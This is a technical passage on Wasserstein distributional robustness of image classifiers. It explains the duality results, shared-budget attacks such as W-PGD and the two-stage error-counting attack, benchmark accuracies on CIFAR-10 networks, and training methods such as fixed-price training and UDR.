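$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big] \;=\; \max_{Q:\,W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

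The right side is at least as large because moving every image to the worst point in its own ball moves no image further than ε, so the resulting distribution is one of those on the right. It is also no larger. Any Q in the W∞ ball can be produced by a plan that moves no mass further than ε, so all the mass that started at an image x is still inside x's ball, where its loss can't exceed the maximum.

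Staib and Jegelka (2017) proved this equality in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*. Pydi and Jog (2019) gave a more careful proof in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, which allows the attacker to choose changes at random and avoids cases where the average on the left side is not well defined. So PGD-AT already trains against a W∞ distributional adversary.

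TRADES needs one adjustment because its penalty compares the predictions on an altered image and on its original, and the distribution of altered images alone doesn't include which original each one came from. Bui and colleagues therefore put two copies of the image in every sample and let the attacker alter only one of them.

### Limiting the average movement

For a finite p of at least 1, the p-Wasserstein distance is

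$$W_p(P,Q) = \min_{\text{plans}}\ \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\|x-x'\|^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}$$

where the plan moves mass from x to x′. W₁ is the average distance moved under the cheapest plan, and W₂ is the root mean square. A larger p makes long moves count for more, and in the limit only the longest one matters, which gives W∞.

Suppose an attacker moves one of four images by a distance of 2 and leaves the rest alone. If the images are so far apart that the optimal transport plan matches each original to its own perturbed version, then W₁ is 2/4 = 0.5, W₂ is √(4/4) = 1 and W∞ is 2. A budget of 1 therefore allows this attack under W₁ and W₂ but not under W∞.

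Every W_p ball contains the W∞ ball of the same radius, because if no image moves further than ε, the average of the p-th powers of the distances can't exceed ε^p. An attacker limited only by W_p can therefore do everything a pointwise attacker can, and possibly more. Staib and Jegelka conclude that a model's worst-case loss over the W_p ball is also an upper bound on its loss under pointwise attacks of radius ε, though the reverse does not hold.

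The p in W_p is chosen separately from the norm that measures the change to a single image. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes p as controlling flexibility between images and the norm as controlling flexibility between pixels. For example, a W₂ attacker can measure each image's change in the ℓ∞ norm.

### One price for every image

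For n images, the W_p limit requires the average of the p-th powers of the distances the images move to be at most ε^p. This ignores, for now, that the attacker may split an image's probability mass. Moving one image further leaves less of the budget for the others, so the maximisation no longer separates into one problem per image. Clipping each image to its own ball is easy, but PGD's projection step must now return the whole data set to a W_p ball, a calculation that depends on every image, as Bai, He and colleagues (2025) note in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*.

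One way round this is to replace the limit with a price. Let the attacker pay λ ≥ 0 for each unit of distance raised to the power p. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the TRADES paper, which is 1/β.) For any Q in the W_p ball,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_Q[L] + \lambda\big(\varepsilon^p - W_p(P,Q)^p\big) \;\le\; \lambda\varepsilon^p + \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\max_{x'}\big\{L(\theta,x',y)-\lambda\|x-x'\|^p\big\}\Big]$$

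The first step adds a nonnegative amount, since Q is within the budget. The second holds because no transport plan can do better than moving each image to the point that maximizes its loss minus the penalty for moving there.

Every price therefore gives an upper bound on the damage. Under mild conditions the lowest of these bounds is exact, a fact known as strong duality:

$$\max_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[L] \;=\; \min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon^p + \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\max_{x'}\big\{L(\theta,x',y)-\lambda\|x-x'\|^p\big\}\Big]\Big\}$$

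Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) state this result for continuous losses and costs in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. It also holds for a count of errors, which is not continuous. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021) use it in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*.

Once λ is fixed, the maximum on the right is again a separate search for each image. The attacker makes a change whenever it raises the loss by more than the penalty for that change, and the images are linked only by sharing the same λ. Bui and colleagues argue that a training method with a fixed λ therefore uses only local information, just as PGD does, and that λ has to adapt during training to include information about the other images. This seems right, since a number chosen in advance can't reflect where the images currently lie.

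### Four images and a budget of 1

Suppose a classifier labels four images correctly, and their distances from the decision boundary are 0.2, 0.4, 1.2 and 2.0. An image counts as an error once it reaches the boundary. The attacker has a budget of 1.

A pointwise attacker can move each image by up to 1, which is enough to cause misclassification of the first two images but not the other two, so accuracy falls to 50%. The squared lengths of the two successful changes, averaged over all four images, come to only 0.05.

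A W₂ attacker may let that average rise to 1, so the four squared distances may add up to 4.

| Image | Distance | Squared distance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 4.00 | 5.64 |

Every error counts equally, so the attacker should start with the images that need the least budget. Ho-Nguyen and Wright identify this as a fractional knapsack problem, for which this order is optimal. The first three images use 1.64 of the budget and leave 2.36, but the fourth needs 4. An attacker who works with distributions can split that image, moving 59% of its probability mass to the boundary and leaving 41% where it was. Accuracy falls to 0.41/4, or 10.25%.

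Splitting an image can mean altering it 59% of the times it comes up. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) note in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that the optimal attack on N images needs at most N + 1 destinations, so at most one image has to be split. With 10,000 test images, that changes accuracy by no more than 0.01 percentage points. The effect is much larger with only four images, where an attacker who couldn't split the last one would leave accuracy at 25%.

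The dual confirms that the attack above is optimal. At λ = 1/4, fooling an image at distance d gains 1 − d²/4, or nothing if that is negative. The four gains are 0.99, 0.96, 0.64 and 0, which average 0.6475. Adding λε² = 0.25 gives an upper bound of 0.8975 on the error of any W₂ attack, and the attack above reaches it, leaving an accuracy of 10.25%. Other values of λ give looser bounds, such as 0.918 at λ = 0.2. The bound is tightest at λ = 1/4 because the penalty for moving the fourth image, 4 × 1/4 = 1, then equals the gain from an error.

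A W₁ budget limits total distance rather than total squared distance, so long moves use relatively little of it. The four distances add up to 3.8 and the budget allows 4, so the attacker can get all four images misclassified, which reduces accuracy to 0%. Le and colleagues found the same ordering of the three attackers on trained networks.

Accuracy also depends on which images share a budget. Pydi and Jog define a version in which each class has its own. If the first two images were ships and the last two trucks, the W₂ attacker would have budget left over from the ships but couldn't use it on the trucks, and accuracy would be 21.5%.

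### A fixed price may match the wrong budget

The example also shows why λ is hard to choose in advance. If λ is slightly above 1/4, the attacker leaves the fourth image alone and the average squared movement is 0.41. If λ is slightly below 1/4, the attacker moves the whole image and the average jumps to 1.41. Only λ = 1/4 is consistent with a budget of 1, but at that value the attacker is indifferent about the fourth image, so λ doesn't determine how much of it to move. Bai, He and colleagues point out more generally that a fixed λ may be optimal for some budget but need not be close to optimal for the intended one.

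The right value of λ also changes as the classifier does. If training doubled all four distances, only the first two images would still be worth attacking at λ = 1/4, and the average squared movement would fall to 0.20. Using the full budget of 1 would require lowering λ to about 0.17. A training method that holds λ constant may therefore face a weaker attacker as the classifier improves.

### The same mistakes, weighted differently

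A shared-budget attacker who wants as many errors as possible fools the images nearest the boundary first, as does a pointwise attacker whose radius gradually grows. The W₂ attacker in the example fools every image less than 2 from the boundary and moves part of the probability mass of the image at exactly 2 across it. In general, the cut-off distance is λ^(−1/p), where the penalty for moving an image to the boundary equals the gain from misclassifying it.

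If we knew a classifier's exact accuracy at every pointwise radius, we could calculate its accuracy under any shared budget. Sharing the budget gives weight to errors beyond the radius ε, which a pointwise test at that radius does not measure, but it does not reveal a new kind of error.

Sharing the budget can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose that for a second classifier, all four images lie at a distance of 1.01. A pointwise attacker with radius 1 can't fool it, so its robust accuracy is 100%, twice that of the first classifier. But a W₂ attacker with a budget of 1 needs a squared distance of only 1.0201 per image and can fool 3.92 of the four, which leaves an accuracy of 2.0%, against 10.25% for the first classifier. The ranking reverses because the pointwise test counts an image just outside the radius the same as one well outside it.

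Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove a related result for W₁. If some classifier can label every sample correctly and the shared budget is small enough, the best classifier is the one that keeps the nearest sample as far from the boundary as possible. Under the pointwise objective, all classifiers that keep every sample further than ε from the boundary are equally good, because they all have zero errors.

All of this concerns the number of errors, but training usually minimises cross-entropy. The dual holds for both, but they can rank classifiers differently. Le and colleagues proved that, for every p including infinity, a classifier with robust error near 100% can have a lower worst-case cross-entropy than one with zero robust error. A method that lowers the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball may therefore not raise accuracy over the same ball.

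### An attack, or an unrepresentative sample?

So far the ball has described how an attacker can change the data. It can also describe how far the training sample may be from the true distribution, which new images come from. If the true distribution lies in a ball around the sample, the worst-case loss over that ball is an upper bound on the average loss on new images, even without an attacker.

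Staib and Jegelka use one W_p ball to account for both sampling error and attacks. Suppose the true distribution lies within W_p distance ε₁ of the training sample, and a pointwise attacker can move each new image by up to ε₂. By the triangle inequality, the attacked distribution lies within ε₁ + ε₂ of the training sample, so training against a W_p ball of that radius would cover both.

In *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024) treat the attack and the sampling error separately, using a fixed radius for the attack and a W₁ ball for the sampling error. They argue that increasing the pointwise radius is a poor remedy for overfitting, because a W∞ ball usually has to be very large before it gives a useful guarantee about new data. Suppose 0.1% of real images are of a rare kind, at a distance of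 5 from anything in the sample. These images make the W∞ distance between the sample and the real distribution at least 5, but they may add only about 0.005 to the W₁ distance.

The cost of changing labels also needs different treatment. An infinite cost makes sense for an attacker, who can't change what an image really shows. But a random sample may contain slightly too many ships, and an infinite label cost would then put the true distribution infinitely far from the sample distribution. Selvi and colleagues therefore use a finite cost.

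At the usual radius, the guarantee about new images probably doesn't apply to image data. The W₁ distance between the sample and the true distribution is at least the average distance from a new image to the nearest training image. Two different photographs of ships will almost always differ by far more than 8/255 in at least one pixel value, so a ball of that radius around the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images is very unlikely to contain the true distribution. A large enough sample would bring it inside, as Staib and Jegelka say, but that could take an impossible number of photographs. Training against a shared budget might still help with new images, but experiments would have to show that.

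### Does a real attacker have a shared budget?

An obvious objection to the attack reading is that someone who submits altered photographs one at a time has no budget to share. Making a small change to one photograph does not allow a larger change to the next. If the real limit is that a person must not notice the change, it applies to each photograph separately, which is the pointwise model.

Limiting only the average perturbation also permits changes that anyone would notice. Turning an image uniformly grey moves it by at most 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm, so with a budget of 8/255, a W₁ attacker could do this to 6.3% of all images and a W₂ attacker to 0.39%. It would be unfair to blame a classifier for misclassifying those images.

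Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, defend the average limit by arguing that an attacker may change some images more than others. Natural changes, such as those from lighting and weather, also differ in size from one image to the next. This is a good argument against giving every image the same radius, but a weaker one for holding the average at ε, since an attacker who can freely choose the size of each change has no obvious reason to keep to an average.

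The dual suggests a better justification for using a Wasserstein ball. Suppose that larger changes are more likely to get the attacker caught, and that the expected penalty for changing an image by d is λd². This attacker treats each image separately, but makes the same choices as a W₂ attacker whose budget corresponds to λ, apart from ties. A Wasserstein ball is then a reasonable model of an attacker for whom large changes are possible but risky. How well it fits depends on whether the real penalty grows like d², which nobody can assume in general.

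This also affects how much the attacker must know. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the pointwise attacker as choosing a change after seeing the model and the data point, and the distributional attacker as choosing after seeing the model and the whole training distribution. An attacker with a shared budget needs the distribution to work out how heavily to penalize perturbation size. If that penalty is already set, the attacker needs only the model and the current image.

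Another reply is to drop the attacker and use the ball for natural changes in the data. Kumar and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for a classifier that adds random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every input. If the data shift by at most ε in W₁, measured with the ℓ2 norm, accuracy changes by at most

$$\psi(\varepsilon) = \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

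where erf is the error function from statistics. An average shift of a tenth of σ can cost at most 4 points of accuracy, and a shift of σ at most 38. The proof starts with a single image. If it moves by d, the noisy versions before and after still overlap, so the chance of a correct answer changes by at most ψ(d). Because ψ flattens out as d grows, the average of ψ(d) over all images is never more than ψ of the average distance. However unevenly the shift falls on different images, the same guarantee holds.

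Whether a shift counts as small depends on how distance is measured. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier for which cows appear on beaches much more often in testing than in training. Beaches and grass differ greatly in pixel values, so a small Wasserstein ball around the training data doesn't cover this change. For colour shifts, Kumar and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the strength of the colour adjustment instead of the change in pixel values, but this works only for kinds of change that someone has anticipated.

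## How much more vulnerable are trained classifiers to a shared budget?

A network that withstands pointwise attacks can still lose a lot of accuracy to an attacker with a shared budget. One strong CIFAR-10 network keeps 67% accuracy under AutoAttack at radius 8/255. With a W₂ budget of the same size, its accuracy is 52% under the first attack designed for such budgets and 35% under a later one. Some drop is expected because a W₂ attacker can do everything a pointwise attacker can, but the size of the drop varies even between networks with nearly equal pointwise accuracy.

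### Moving images in proportion to their gradients

These measurements are recent. According to Bai and colleagues, until 2023 even papers that used a distributional attacker to justify a training method tested their networks with pointwise attacks. The attack by Bai and colleagues starts from the budget and needs no penalty λ.

For a small budget, the loss is nearly linear in the change. Moving image i a distance dᵢ in the best direction raises its loss by about gᵢdᵢ, where gᵢ is the size of its loss gradient. For ℓ∞ changes, the best direction is the gradient's sign, as in FGSM, and gᵢ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A W₂ attacker with budget ε then has to solve

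$$\max_{d_1,\dots,d_n}\ \frac1n\sum_i g_i d_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_i d_i^2\le\varepsilon^2$$

Moving image i slightly further gains loss at rate gᵢ and uses up budget at rate 2dᵢ. The ratio of the two must be the same for every image, or the attacker could gain by shifting budget from one image to another. So each image should move in proportion to its gradient:

$$d_i = \varepsilon\,\frac{g_i}{\Upsilon},\qquad \Upsilon=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_j g_j^2}$$

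Bai and colleagues prove that the average loss rises by εΥ to first order, meaning that the approximation error shrinks faster than ε does.

If two images have gradient norms of 1 and 3 and the budget is 8/255, Υ is √5, or about 2.24, so the first image moves 3.6/255 and the second 10.7/255. The average loss rises by about 0.070, compared with 0.063 if both images had moved 8/255. There would be no gain if the two norms were equal.

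For other values of p, the distance is proportional to gᵢ raised to the power 1/(p − 1). As p grows, the exponent approaches zero and every image's distance approaches ε, as in FGSM. As p falls towards 1, nearly all of the budget goes to the image with the steepest loss.

For most networks, 8/255 is too large for the linear approximation, so the attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradients at each one. Bai and colleagues call this W-PGD. If the root mean square change exceeds the budget, the projection shrinks every image's change by the same factor, so a large change to one image reduces the changes to all the others. An exact projection would need the optimal transport plan for the whole test set, which takes too much computation, so W-PGD pairs each image with its own altered version. This pairing never understates the distance moved, so the attack stays within its budget.

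### Budget wasted on existing errors

Cross-entropy is a poor loss for this attack because its gradient tends to be largest on images that the classifier already gets wrong. With two classes, the gradient with respect to the class scores is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct class. If that probability is 0.9 for one image and 0.1 for another, and the network's scores are equally sensitive to changes in either image, the second image's gradient is nine times as large. With a budget of 8/255, the second image moves 11.2/255 and the first only 1.2/255, so almost 99% of the squared budget goes to an image that was already misclassified.

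A pointwise attacker doesn't have this problem, since a misclassified image can't use up another image's allowance. AutoAttack's score-ratio loss, DLR, works well pointwise but also keeps rising after an image is wrong. Bai and colleagues therefore cut it off at zero. Their rectified loss, ReDLR, is

$$\mathrm{ReDLR}(z,y)=\begin{cases}-\dfrac{z_y-z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}} & \text{if the classifier is right}\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

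where z_y is the correct class's score and z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and z₍₃₎ are the three highest scores. If the correct class scores 1 and another class scores 2, the loss is zero and so is its gradient. That image stays where it is and leaves the budget to images that are still classified correctly.

The choice of loss made an enormous difference. Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench:

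| Attack | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, AutoAttack | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| W₂, cross-entropy | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| W₂, DLR | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| W₂, ReDLR | 45.46% | 61.69% |

The 79.00% is far above the pointwise result, which can only mean that the attack failed. Testing with DLR alone would have made these networks look far more robust than they are.

### The first measurements

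In 2025, Bai and colleagues measured both kinds of accuracy for five networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They used 20-step PGD on cross-entropy for the pointwise attack and 20-step W-PGD on ReDLR for the W₂ attack.

| Network | Extra training images | Pointwise | W₂ | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES (2019) | None | 57.05% | 42.99% | 14.1 |
| Chen and Lee (2024) | None | 60.14% | 43.76% | 16.4 |
| Gowal and colleagues (2020) | Web images | 66.44% | 50.99% | 15.5 |
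| Cui and colleagues (2023) | 20 million synthetic | 70.92% | 53.16% | 17.8 |
| Wang and colleagues (2023) | 20 million synthetic | 70.62% | 52.14% | 18.5 |

The network by Wang and colleagues is 13.6 points ahead of TRADES under the pointwise attack but only 9.2 points ahead under the W₂ attack. It therefore keeps about two-thirds of its lead under an attack it was not trained against.

Stronger attacks could lower the accuracies in both columns. AutoAttack reduces the TRADES network to 53.08% and the network by Wang and colleagues to 67.31%, so their pointwise accuracies under 20-step PGD were three or four points too high. In the 2023 tests, 50 steps of W-PGD reduced the networks' accuracies to 40.05% and 52.03%, which are 13.0 and 15.3 points below the AutoAttack figures.

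The gap is already large at small budgets. On the TRADES network, a W₂ budget of 2/255 reduces accuracy to 71.68%. 50-step PGD needs a pointwise radius twice as large, 4/255, to reduce it to about the same level (71.15%).

### W-PGD was far from the worst case

Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks*, tried a different attack, which moves half of every image's probability mass up to 16/255 and leaves the other half in place. The average movement therefore stays within a W₁ budget of 8/255. The attack left the network by Wang and colleagues with 60.96% accuracy, a weaker result than W-PGD's even though a W₁ budget allows more than a W₂ budget of the same size. Because half of the mass never moves, the attack can't lower accuracy below half the natural accuracy, or 46% for this network.

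The result is still useful because it gives the network's accuracy at a larger radius. Natural accuracy is 92.44%, so the mixture can average 60.96% only if accuracy on the moved half is about 29.5%. That figure and the 67.31% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 are enough to design a better W₂ attack by hand. With distances in units of 1/255, the budget allows an average squared movement of 64. Fooling the 25.1% of images that AutoAttack can fool at 8/255 uses at most 0.251 × 64, or about 16. The remaining 48 is enough to move another 18.7% of images by 16/255, which uses 256 per image. This lowers accuracy to 48.6%, compared with 52% under W-PGD.

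So W-PGD fails to find a better attack that needs only pointwise adversarial examples at two radii. One likely reason is that W-PGD maximises a loss rather than the number of errors. Suppose two images need the same rise in loss to become errors, and their gradients are 1 and 3. The second needs to move only a third as far as the first, but W-PGD's first step moves it three times as far. ReDLR stops an image once it crosses the boundary, but an image that moves a long way without crossing still uses up budget without adding an error.

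### Counting errors directly

*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, a 2026 revision of the paper by Le and colleagues, examines this mismatch between losses and errors. Its theorems cover how losses rank classifiers, but not how they rank attacks. A loss ranks classifiers in the same order as robust error does, for every data set and radius, only if it is a positive multiple of the error count plus a constant for each label. Cross-entropy does not have this form because it also rewards confidence.

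For example, suppose two classifiers are attacked on a task with two classes. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 on every image, so it makes no errors, and its cross-entropy is 0.67. The second gives the correct class a probability of 0.49 on 60% of images and 0.99 on the rest, so it is wrong 60% of the time, but its cross-entropy is only 0.43. Le and colleagues also found a milder case among trained CIFAR-10 networks, where one network had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy than another at every value of p they plotted.

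The same mismatch can misdirect an attack. With two classes, lowering the correct class's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the loss ten times as much as lowering it from 0.51 to 0.49, but only the second change causes an error.

Their revised attack uses a loss only to find candidate points:

1. Run a search from each image and keep a set of the points it finds.
2. Mark each point as right or wrong. Then choose how much of each image's probability mass to put on each point, so that the total error is as high as the budget allows.

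The second stage can split an image among several points, but it needs to do so for at most one image in the test set. Its main advantage is that it can return an image to its starting point if the search never fooled it, and spend the saved budget elsewhere. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Network | Pointwise, AutoAttack | W₂, W-PGD alone | W₂, two stages with W-PGD search | W₂, two stages with own search |
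|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked RobustBench entry | 73.71% | 58.72% | 46.35% | 42.57% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), WRN-82-8 | 71.59% | 56.80% | 43.83% | 39.47% |
| Wang and colleagues (2023), WRN-28-10 | 67.31% | 52.34% | 39.26% | 34.73% |
| Xu and colleagues (2023), WRN-28-10 | 63.89% | 52.38% | 41.55% | 40.76% |
| Sehwag and colleagues (2022), ResNet-18 | 55.54% | 46.71% | 31.42% | 25.19% |

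For the network by Wang and colleagues, adding the second stage to the W-PGD search lowers accuracy by 13 points. Replacing W-PGD with the new search lowers it by another 4.5 points. The drop from pointwise to W₂ accuracy is then 32.6 points, about twice the drop measured with W-PGD. Under a W₁ budget of the same size, the revised attack reduces accuracy to 21.74%, compared with 60.96% for the 2025 version.

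The two-stage attack with its own search gave the lowest W₂ accuracy on all 18 networks across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, including a tie at 0% on an ordinarily trained network. It left some of the smaller networks with almost no accuracy. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, a ResNet-18 had 25.66% accuracy under the best pointwise attack tested and 2.65% under the two-stage attack.

These figures are only upper bounds on W₂ accuracy, since the second stage can use only the points that the search found. Bai and colleagues used the first-order formula for the loss to derive a quick estimate of a lower bound. For the TRADES network under a W₂ budget of 1/255, they estimate that at least 86% of its natural accuracy remains, while their attack leaves 96%. At a pointwise radius of 8/255, however, the estimate is higher than AutoAttack's result for some networks, so it is not a valid lower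 bound in those cases. No certificate rules out W₂ accuracy well below 35% for the network by Wang and colleagues.

### What the gap says about pointwise accuracy

The attack built by hand from two pointwise results accounts for more than half of the 32.6-point drop, and all its additional errors come from images moved 16/255. The gap is therefore not evidence that pointwise attacks missed errors inside the 8/255 ball. The two-stage attack leaves 34.73% accuracy, compared with 29.5% when every image may move 16/255. On the attacks known so far, a W₂ budget of 8/255 does somewhat less damage to this network than doubling the pointwise radius.

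Comparing networks under the same attack is more informative, because then both face an attacker with the same allowance. The 2023 tests by Bai and colleagues include these CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255:

| Network | Pointwise, AutoAttack | W₂, 50-step W-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT with early stopping (Rice and colleagues, 2020) | 53.42% | 43.66% |
| TRADES (2019) | 53.08% | 40.05% |
| Chen and colleagues (2020) | 51.56% | 29.66% |
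| Addepalli and colleagues (2021), ResNet-18 | 51.06% | 42.91% |
| *Fast is better than free* (2020) | 43.21% | 36.96% |

The networks from Chen et al. and Addepalli et al. differ by half a point under AutoAttack, which tests each image separately, and by 13 points under W-PGD. The FGSM-trained network from *Fast is better than free* trails the Chen et al. network by 8 points under AutoAttack but leads it by 7 under W-PGD. So a leaderboard that ranks by pointwise accuracy at one radius can favour networks that are fooled on many images by perturbations just outside the ball.

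These W₂ rankings are uncertain, though, because W-PGD overstates some networks' accuracy more than others'. In the results of Le and colleagues, the WRN-82-8 by Bartoldson and colleagues is 4.4 points more accurate than the network by Xu and colleagues under W-PGD, but 1.3 points less accurate under the two-stage attack. A W₂ difference of a few points is therefore weak evidence until stronger attacks confirm it. The 13-point difference is harder to dismiss, but it too was measured only with W-PGD.

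## Does training against a shared budget make classifiers more robust?

Training against a shared budget has made classifiers more robust in several experiments, but it is doubtful that sharing the budget is the reason. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the best-tested method of this kind adds only 0.5 to 0.9 points of accuracy under AutoAttack when the baseline is strong. Fine-tuning against W-PGD, the attack for W₂ budgets, raises accuracy under that attack by 1 to 10 points, but it lowers pointwise accuracy for networks originally trained on extra images.

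### Training at a fixed price

Sinha and colleagues fix the price λ before training instead of the budget, which turns the attacker's problem back into a separate search for each image. Gradient ascent, starting from the natural image x, looks for the point x′ that maximises

$$L(\theta,x',y)-\lambda\|x'-x\|_2^2$$

An ordinary gradient step on θ then lowers the loss at x′. There is no ball or projection, so only the distance penalty limits how far the image moves.

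This search is easy if the penalty λ on squared distance is large enough. Suppose that along one direction the loss at distance t from the image is 1 + t + 3t². At λ = 4, the attacker's objective is 1 + t − t², which has a single peak at t = 0.5 that gradient ascent will find. At λ = 13, the peak is at t = 0.05, so the attacker barely moves. At λ = 2, the objective is 1 + t + t², which has no peak. How far the attacker goes then depends on the shape of the loss further out, and gradient ascent may stop at a poor local maximum.

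In general, the objective has a single peak if λ is more than half of L, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss gradient can change as the image changes. The maximiser is then unique, so Danskin's theorem gives an exact gradient for the training step. Sinha and colleagues prove that training converges to a stationary point at the same rate as ordinary training, up to a small error from stopping each search early. Their proof needs a smooth loss, which rules out ReLU networks, so they use ELU units, which replace the ReLU's sharp corner with a curve.

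A high penalty on perturbations also makes it possible to certify the result. Because the search finds the true maximum, the dual gives a computable upper bound on the worst-case loss for a given test set. Sinha and colleagues also extend this bound to the distribution that new images come from, but they concede that the extra statistical term may be too large for practical use in security. Both bounds apply to the loss rather than the number of errors.

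On MNIST, they compared their method with PGD training, setting the ℓ2 radius to the root mean square distance that their own attack moved the images. The attack's objective was concave, as the guarantee requires, for 98% of the training images. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on clean images, and the network trained with a fixed penalty on perturbation distance made fewer errors than the PGD-trained one under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ PGD attacks.

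The advantage did not extend to large perturbations. When the penalty was halved, the objective stopped being concave for more than 10% of the images, and the methods performed more similarly. Compared with PGD training with a large ℓ∞ radius, the fixed-penalty method did better on natural images and under small attacks but worse under large ones, especially ℓ∞ attacks. Sinha and colleagues say that at large budgets their method becomes a heuristic like the others.

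Staib and Jegelka turned to Wasserstein distances partly because it is hard to reason about how adversarial training affects perturbations of unseen test images. Their training method also uses the dual to search for worst-case changes. Bui and colleagues report that, in Staib and Jegelka's MNIST experiments, both this method and the fixed-penalty method were less robust than PGD-AT. That need not contradict the earlier MNIST result, because the fixed-penalty method had an advantage only for small perturbations.

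The guarantee is hard to use on larger networks. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* that a useful perturbation penalty for a deep network is usually far below the level that makes the search easy. A penalty high enough for the guarantee keeps the perturbed images so close to the originals that the training is almost the same as ordinary training.

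Bui and colleagues ran the fixed-price method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 at several prices. They measured AutoAttack accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on 1,000 test images:

| Training | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, λ = 5 | 90.9% | 13.7% |
| Fixed price, λ = 1 | 86.7% | 32.6% |
| Fixed price, λ = 0.5 | 83.7% | 39.8% |
| Fixed price, λ = 0.25 | 79.4% | 43.6% |
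| Fixed price, λ = 0.1 | 71.6% | 45.2% |
| Fixed price, λ = 0.05 | 65.0% | 43.4% |
| PGD-AT with natural-loss term | 86.4% | 42.5% |

At about the same natural accuracy as PGD-AT, the network trained with a fixed distance penalty is 10 points less robust, and matching PGD-AT's robustness lowers its natural accuracy by about seven points. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the method was designed to penalize ℓ2 distance, while these attacks are limited in ℓ∞. Even so, it gives no reason to prefer a fixed penalty at the usual radius.

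### A price that adapts during training

Since a fixed λ can't reflect the other images, Bui and colleagues adjust it during training. Their framework, unified distributional robustness (UDR), works with the losses of both PGD-AT and TRADES.

Each sample, with its two copies of the image, is a triple (x, x, y), which the attacker may turn into (x′, x″, y′) at a cost of

$$c = d(x,x') + \infty\cdot d(x,x'') + \infty\cdot \mathbf 1[y\ne y']$$

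where d is the distance between two images, the last term applies only if the label changes, and ∞ times zero counts as zero. Only the first copy can therefore change at a finite cost. For TRADES, the loss of the altered triple is the natural loss at x″ plus β times the KL divergence between the predictions at x′ and x″. For PGD-AT, it is the cross-entropy at x′, with or without the natural loss at x″.

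To recover the standard methods, Bui and colleagues make the cost infinite whenever x′ is further than ε from x. The dual objective for one image is then the largest value of

$$L(x') + \lambda\big(\varepsilon - d(x,x')\big)$$

over the points in its ball, where L stands for whichever training loss applies. The second term is never negative inside the ball, so no positive price can bring this below the pointwise maximum. As λ approaches zero the second term vanishes, which leaves exactly the pointwise maximum. At λ = 0 itself nothing limits the search, so the value there is at least as high. The lowest value of the dual is therefore the objective of PGD-AT or TRADES.

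This proves that the standard methods are special cases, but not that the general method is better. In these special cases, no image may move further than ε, so the average movement can't exceed ε either. The shared budget therefore adds no further limit, and the penalty for using it falls to zero.

For training, Bui and colleagues soften the infinite wall into a steep slope:

$$\hat c(x,x') = \begin{cases} d(x,x') & \text{if } d(x,x')<\varepsilon\\[1mm] \varepsilon + \dfrac{d(x,x')-\varepsilon}{\tau} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

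A small τ makes the penalty for distance beyond ε very large. Bui and colleagues call the result a soft ball, and each training step uses it as follows.

1. Start each image at a random point in its ball. At every search step, move each pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction of its gradient's sign, then pull it back towards the original by an amount that grows with λ. There is no clipping to the ball.
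2. Compare the average cost over the batch with ε, and update the price by λ ← λ − η(ε − average ĉ), where η is a small learning rate. If the images stayed closer than the budget allows, the price falls and later searches can go further. If they went too far, it rises.
3. Take a gradient step on θ at the perturbed images.

The second step is the only link between images. If the images in a batch move too far, this step raises the penalty for moving all later images.

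### Results with AutoAttack

The fairest test uses a wide residual network (WRN-34-10) on CIFAR-10, with PGD-AT in its original form, without the natural-loss term. The PGD-AT and TRADES baselines score 52.12% and 53.82% under AutoAttack, almost exactly what Pang and colleagues obtained after tuning the training settings. AWP, the third method in the table, perturbs both the images and the network's weights during training.

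| Training | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 | C&W attack, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 84.93% | 52.12% | 40.85% |
| UDR version | 84.60% | 52.98% | 47.31% |
| TRADES | 85.70% | 53.82% | 47.65% |
| UDR version | 84.93% | 54.45% | 49.14% |
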